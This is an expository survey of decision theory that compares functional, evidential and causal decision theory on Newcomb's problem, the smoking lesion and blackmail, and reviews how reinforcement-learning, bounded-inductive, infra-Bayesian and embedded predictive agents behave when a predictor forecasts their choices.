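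Spurious reasoning can also survive an early decision point. In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent can prove that crossing is worth 0, it will cross only as an experiment, so crossing will be worth 0. Löb's theorem turns this argument into a proof that crossing is worth 0, so the agent stays where it is. An earlier decision point delays the proof but does not prevent it, as long as f keeps growing. Demski only sketched this argument, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it works.

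### If one's decision procedure gave a different answer

Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT) (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2017). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function, rather than which act, would lead to the best outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither influences the other. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". If the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, its forecast depends in this way on the function's output. When the agent imagines its function outputting "one box", it must also imagine the predictor forecasting one-boxing. With a predictor that is right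 99% of the time, one-boxing then has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

EDT gives the same figures, but it differs from FDT on the smoking lesion. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent keeps its probability of cancer the same whether it imagines smoking or abstaining, and it smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by asking which commitments a causalist would accept. She would commit in advance to taking one box, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because abstaining would not protect her from cancer.

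FDT's recommendation therefore depends on the predictor's method in a way that EDT's and CDT's do not. If the predictor simulates the agent or reasons about its program, FDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor reads a gene, as in Pollock's story, the gene is like the lesion, and FDT presumably recommends taking both. For Neal's statistical predictor, the recommendation seems to depend on how many people in the predictor's sample reason as the agent does. If few of them follow FDT, supposing that FDT had a different output would hardly change the statistics.

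Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking one box when the agent has computed the forecast or can see into the boxes. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls such advice "insane". His clearest example is a blackmailer who predicts people's responses extremely well but not perfectly. The victim can avoid ruin with a single payment of $1. FDT tells the victim to refuse, because people whose decision procedure leads them to refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this victim is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

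Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. If a causalist and an FDT agent both see a million dollars in a transparent box, the causalist leaves with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent finds the box full. Even then, they could do worse if someone punished FDT agents and rewarded causalists. Schwarz would rather build a causalist agent that cares about others and has some pride. It would cooperate with its twin and refuse to pay blackmailers. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

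In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. The example works because an agent following FDT evaluates an act by supposing that everyone who follows FDT gets the same advice, including people who made their choice long ago.

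Schwarz's technical objection is harder to answer. The agent's decision function has only one output for a given problem, so supposing any other output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics, a falsehood implies every statement. If the function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no method for calculating probabilities under such a supposition, and they treat finding one as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz asks why they do not instead have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, since this could be true without contradicting mathematics.

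This is another form of the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. A resource-bounded agent has a partial answer, because it may not yet have computed its own output. Until it does, neither output contradicts anything it has proved, and it can use the prices in its market to estimate what goes with each. But it is then conditioning on its act, as EDT recommends, so it may lose FDT's reason for smoking. Once it knows its output, it has no answer. A contributor to *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* acknowledges that people face a further obstacle because they do not know their own source code, so it is unclear which function they are supposed to imagine giving a different output.

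### Extensions of EDT, or rivals to both theories?

| | Forecast not yet computed | Forecast already computed | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Abstain, unless self-knowledge screens off the act |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Policy selection from a suitable early point | One box | One box | As EDT would advise at that point |
| FDT, if the predictor models the agent | One box | One box | Smoke |

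Policy selection is best understood as an extension of EDT. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski says that "EDT-like conditioning" is all the agent has, and that the agent gets better results by conditioning from an earlier state. He does not think there is one correct state to use. An evidentialist who adopts policy selection keeps her formula but gives up the principle that she should use everything she knows when she acts.

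FDT is a rival to both theories. Like CDT, it evaluates options by what would happen under a supposition, and Schwarz notes that parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper read as if FDT were a version of CDT with unusual views about what would happen. But a causalist who sees that a box is empty will say that she would get nothing if she took only that box. In the blackmail case, FDT also evaluates refusing by considering situations in which nobody threatens the agent and there is nothing to refuse. No standard form of CDT does this.

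In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski says he thinks we should judge a decision theory as a design, by placing it in a problem and seeing how well it does on average across all the situations in which it has to choose. He also sees an agent as a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so he thinks good advice should not make some of them work against others. He therefore rejects the idea that we can reconcile updateless theories with EDT and CDT by saying that updateless theories are about the best policy, while EDT and CDT are about the best act.

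This is a good argument for someone designing an agent, and a causalist designer could accept it if the predictor had not yet examined the design. It is less persuasive to an agent that already knows the million is in the box and has no further decisions to coordinate. Demski also concedes that updateless theories need a starting set of beliefs, including which mathematical truths the agent takes as known, whereas EDT and CDT can work from what the agent knows now. An updateless agent takes both boxes if its starting beliefs include the forecast, but only one if they include just the connection between the forecast and its choice.

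## Agents that learn about the predictor from repeated play

An agent that cannot analyze the predictor may still learn how its choices and the forecasts are correlated by playing many times and recording what it wins. But repetition can turn Newcomb's problem into an easier one. Suppose the predictor always forecasts that the agent will repeat its last choice. Taking one box then costs the agent $1,000 in this round and puts $1,000,000 in the box for the next. If the agent cares about its total winnings, EDT and CDT both recommend one-boxing in every round except the last, because each choice causes the next forecast.

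Repeated play preserves the original problem only if the predictor fills the boxes before each choice and the agent cares only about the current round. The agent's earlier choices may have influenced the forecast, but the agent cannot change those choices now. It would be odd for a person to ignore later rounds, but a programmer can easily build a learner that maximizes only its next payoff.

The learner has to experiment occasionally, or it will have no record of what one of the acts pays. What it learns depends on whether the predictor foresees the experiments.

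### When the predictor knows the odds but not the act

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a common kind of program that learns by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of the reward from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The standard theory of such programs assumes that rewards depend on what the learner does. Bell and colleagues let rewards also depend on the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts.

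A practical example is a trial in which a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers treat the car the same way on both kinds of day, and the trial may favor careful driving. But once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of the cars more often, and journeys take longer than the trial suggested.

Suppose first that the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts each act with 90% accuracy, including acts the learner tries as experiments. The learner's estimated payoffs approach $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so it learns to take one box, as EDT advises. Bell and colleagues note that the ordinary theory covers this case. They consider a different predictor more realistic for computer programs. This predictor may know the program's code, and therefore the probability p that the program takes one box,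 but be unable to foresee each random draw. It fills the opaque box with probability p, as in the rule Aaronson suggested.

| Probability p of taking one box | Average payoff when it takes one | Average payoff when it takes both | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

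Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row, although the best policy is to always take one box. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every act it uses has the highest expected payoff, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes whichever act looks best, it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. Always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy here, because any other policy sometimes takes one box, which pays less than taking both.

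CDT recommends this, but the result favors CDT over EDT less than it might seem to. An evidentialist who knew her own p would also take both boxes, like the agent in Neal's lottery example, because she would learn nothing more about the forecast from her act. EDT favors one-boxing here only if the agent is choosing p itself.

A learner that stops experimenting can settle on more policies, because its estimates for acts it no longer takes can stay wrong. It only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still uses pay the same. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that found the opaque box empty the few times it took both might therefore take one box forever and win a million each time, without discovering that two-boxing would have paid more when the predictor didn't foresee it.

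### Learners that never settle

A learner can also take one box nearly all the time without settling on that policy. Suppose it values each act at the plain average of its past payoffs. While it mostly takes one box, it gets about $1,001,000 whenever it experiments with taking two. Two-boxing eventually has the higher average, so the learner switches, but the predictor foresees this and the learner gets only $1,000. If the two-boxing average comes from 1,000 experiments, two such rounds lower it below $1,000,000, and the learner returns to one-boxing.

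The learner then needs almost 1,000 more experiments before two-boxing looks better again. As experiments become rarer, it takes one box in a growing share of rounds, but it never stops switching. This is consistent with the theorem about ratifiable policies and with the separate conditions that Bell and colleagues derived for how often each act can occur in the long run. The same learner could also settle on two boxes if its early rounds went differently. The same rule can therefore produce choices that match EDT's advice in the first case and CDT's in the second.

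In other problems, a learner that always strongly favors the better-looking act cannot settle. In Death in Damascus, for example, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the person will choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which this learner never does.

A learner whose probabilities change gradually with its estimates can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo is half as bad as in Damascus. It reliably learned to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied the learner's probabilities, where a loss was ten times as bad as a win was good, neither kind of learner appeared to settle. Bell and colleagues could not prove that this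 always happens, but they constructed another problem with three possible acts and proved that the gradual learner never settles in it.

### Rating whole policies

These difficulties arise because the learner rates its acts separately. If it instead tried each policy long enough to see its average payoff, it would find that always taking one box pays $1,000,000 and always taking both pays $1,000. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies usually found that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential value.

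In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that a learner who repeats the acts that have worked well behaves as EDT recommends. He calls the proof trivial. The average payoff an agent has received from an act is an estimate of what to expect given the news that it performs that act. This estimate matches the evidential value only if the next occasion resembles the earlier ones. A learner who has two-boxed only in experiments that the predictor did not foresee will overestimate what regular two-boxing pays.

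A causalist could also prefer the learner that rates policies. If the learner adopts a policy before the predictor reads it, the policy causes the forecast. The causalist would then recommend a one-boxing policy for the same reason Spohn recommends deciding on one box before the examination.

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice in *performative* reinforcement learning, where the program's policy changes its environment. One method retrains the program repeatedly, each time treating the environment produced by its current policy as fixed. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing work aims for policies that are stable under such retraining but may not be the best available. The paper looks for an algorithm that finds the best one. If the predictor reads p, the first retraining would lead to two-boxing, because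 two-boxing pays more whatever the current p is.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for limited agents that face a long series of decisions. They drew partly on logical induction, but their agents test advice about what to do rather than trade in mathematical claims. A hypothesis here is a reasonably fast program that recommends an act in each round and promises a payoff. The agent also states an estimate of what it will receive. It must meet two requirements:

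- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its payoffs on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the payoffs in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction can produce an agent that meets both. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives whatever the act earns. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance each round, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. The allowances shrink enough over time not to distort the agent's average estimate.

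The promises prevent a mistake that a learner could make by comparing only average payoffs. Suppose one rule always picks the largest prize on offer and another often picks a smaller one. If the learner happened to test the first rule mainly in rounds with poor prizes, that rule would look worse. A hypothesis can promise less in a poor round than in a good one, and the agent judges it by whether the payoffs are as high as promised.

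Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees every choice, including the tests. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $1,001,000 falls short by $1,000,000 whenever the agent follows it, so it loses its wealth. When the agent follows a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000, it always receives that amount, so it can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. After that, the agent's estimate is always at least $1,000,000. Its estimates cannot be too high on average, so it must earn that much, which requires taking one box in nearly every round. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the agent learns to earn at least $900,000 on average.

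Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their agents generally choose what EDT recommends in problems of this kind. The agents do not make these choices by calculating evidential values. They aim only for the highest payoff in the current round, so they are not one-boxing to build a reputation.

However, the argument requires a predictor that foresees the tests. Otherwise, testing the hypothesis that promises $1,000,000 might not yield that amount, and the theorem would guarantee the agent only the $1,000 that two-boxing always pays.

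The predictor will be wrong if one of the agent's hypotheses can compute the forecast, always recommends both boxes, and has enough wealth to make any bid. If the forecast is one-boxing, this hypothesis promises $1,001,000 and wins the auction, so the agent takes both boxes. If the forecast is two-boxing, it promises only $1,000 and loses to the hypothesis that recommends one box, so the agent takes one box. To predict such an agent reliably, the predictor would have to keep its forecast from the hypotheses as well as from the agent.

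### Payoff or regret?

Many theories of learning judge a learner by its *regret*, the difference between what it received and what the best act would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues use a variant of Newcomb's problem to show why they reject this standard. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the two acts pay

one box: 1/4 + p/2

two boxes: 1/4 + p/2 + p/4

An agent that always takes one box receives 0.75, while two-boxing would have paid 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes both boxes receives 0.25 and has no regret, because both acts pay the same when p is zero. Minimizing regret therefore leads to the lowest possible payoff. They find it undesirable to require agents to minimize regret.

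Regret compares the acts while holding p fixed, much as CDT holds the contents of the box fixed. A causalist can therefore accept the figures without giving up her view, and repeat Lewis's reply that the one-boxer had a better opportunity and failed to make full use of it. The example still shows that choosing a standard for learners means taking a side between EDT and CDT.

A learner that meets the requirements of Oesterheld and colleagues also settles on a choice in a problem where an ideal agent contradicts itself. The agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 1/2, or an option that pays 1 if its program chooses the guaranteed payoff and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would take one option, it would prefer the other. The learner finds that the second option pays nothing whenever it takes it, so it learns to take the 1/2.

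When two such learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, they can learn either to cooperate or to defect. In the long run, they can reach, or come very close to, most outcomes that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. The theory therefore allows the cooperation that EDT recommends to players who know they are alike, but doesn't ensure it. All of the theory's guarantees are about the long run, so they don't determine how an agent should choose the first time it sees the boxes.

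### Choosing for the worst case

Other learners avoid assigning probabilities to every possibility. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The player doesn't know where in these ranges the probabilities lie, and someone may be changing them. A Bayesian player would assign probabilities to the possibilities and average over them. A worst-case player compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and uses the second machine.

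*Infra-Bayesianism* combines this rule with ordinary probabilities. The agent has a set of models, which can contain probabilities. It scores each policy by its expected payoff under the model that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest score. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps track of what its policy would have earned in them, so that its later choices fit the plan it preferred at the start. Updateless choice has a similar purpose.

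Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built such an agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The clear box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor of accuracy R read p and forecast one-boxing with probability

p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R)

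The agent's average payoff in dollars is 10 times the probability that the opaque box is full, plus 1 − p for the dollar in the clear box, where p is the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. If the predictor's accuracy R is 90%, always taking one box pays $9 on average and always taking both pays $2. Taking one box pays more on average whenever R is above 0.55, the cutoff Neal gives for prizes in this ratio. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent took one box when R was above the cutoff and both boxes when it was below.

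However, this experiment tested how the agent chooses, not how it learns. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues say that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. Because nothing about the setup was uncertain, the worst-case rule had no effect on the agent's choices either. They argue that their agent outperforms a causalist, who would take both boxes, but they did not run causalist or evidentialist agents for comparison. An evidentialist would have made the same choices. A causalist might have too, because the agent picked its policy before the predictor read it, so the policy caused the forecast.

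A different test did include Bayesian agents. In it, the better of two slot machines could be a trap that occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When nearly all the worlds were dangerous, a Bayesian agent that expected safe ones typically fell about 610 short of the best possible result, while the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with correct expectations each fell about 10 short. When nearly all the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it about 40 short, while a Bayesian agent with correct expectations fell less than 1 short.

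The worst-case rule would make a difference in Newcomb's problem if the agent did not know how accurate the predictor was. Suppose it knows only that R is between 0.5 and 0.9, with the same prizes of $1 and $10:

| Policy | Worst accuracy for that policy | Average payoff in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 0.5 | $5.00 |
| Toss a fair coin | All are equally bad | $5.50 |
| Always take both | 0.9 | $2.00 |

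The coin toss is the best policy by this standard, because it makes each forecast equally likely, whatever the accuracy. Neither EDT nor CDT would recommend it. An evidentialist would take one box if her average estimate of the accuracy was above 0.55, and a causalist deliberating after the forecast would take both. If the agent knew that R was at least 0.6, the worst-case rule would recommend always taking one box.

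### Learners that treat their own acts as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a framework that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in November 2025, describes agents that learn to predict their own acts along with everything else. Such an agent considers many possible universes, each of which includes a version of the agent itself. Before it acts, it works out what each act would lead to:

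Pr(result | history, act) = sum over universes of Pr(universe | history, act) × Pr(result | universe, history, act)

The act appears in the first factor because the agent treats it as evidence about which universe it is in. A causalist version would use Pr(universe | history) instead, and learn only from what happened after its acts. The paper adopts the evidential version, so its agents follow EDT by design. It does this partly because the evidential version allows similar agents to cooperate, and partly because current AI models also learn correlations.

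Learning about the predictor from repeated play matters only if the agent thinks that its own policy and the rest of the world are connected. An agent that treats them as independent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent and would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose instead that the agent assigns probability c to universes in which the forecast always matches its act, and that in the others the forecast is independent of the act. One-boxing then has the higher evidential value if c × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so any c above 0.1% is enough.

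The paper works through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents who are identical but do not know it. Each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent starts with some probability that the other is a copy of itself. If the other is not a copy, the agent assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same large collection as its own. With these payoffs, cooperating has higher evidential value than defecting once an agent is more than 50% sure that the other is a copy.

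Suppose each agent starts out 10% sure that the other is a copy. Both defect in the first round because they reason in the same way, and their matching choices are evidence that they are copies. The strength of this evidence depends on how many policies in the collection would have defected anyway. If 5% of them always defect, and each round of defection rules out half of the rest, then after four rounds each agent is just over 50% sure that the other is a copy, and both cooperate from the fifth round on. If 20% of the policies always defect, the agents never become confident enough to cooperate, so they defect forever.

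In the second case, each agent would have found a cooperating partner if it had ever cooperated, but none ever does. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent's predictions about what will actually happen become accurate, but it does not prove this for predictions about acts the agent never takes. Those predictions can also remain inaccurate in Newcomb's problem. An agent that always takes one box and always finds the million cannot tell from its record whether the predictor foresees its choices or fills every box.
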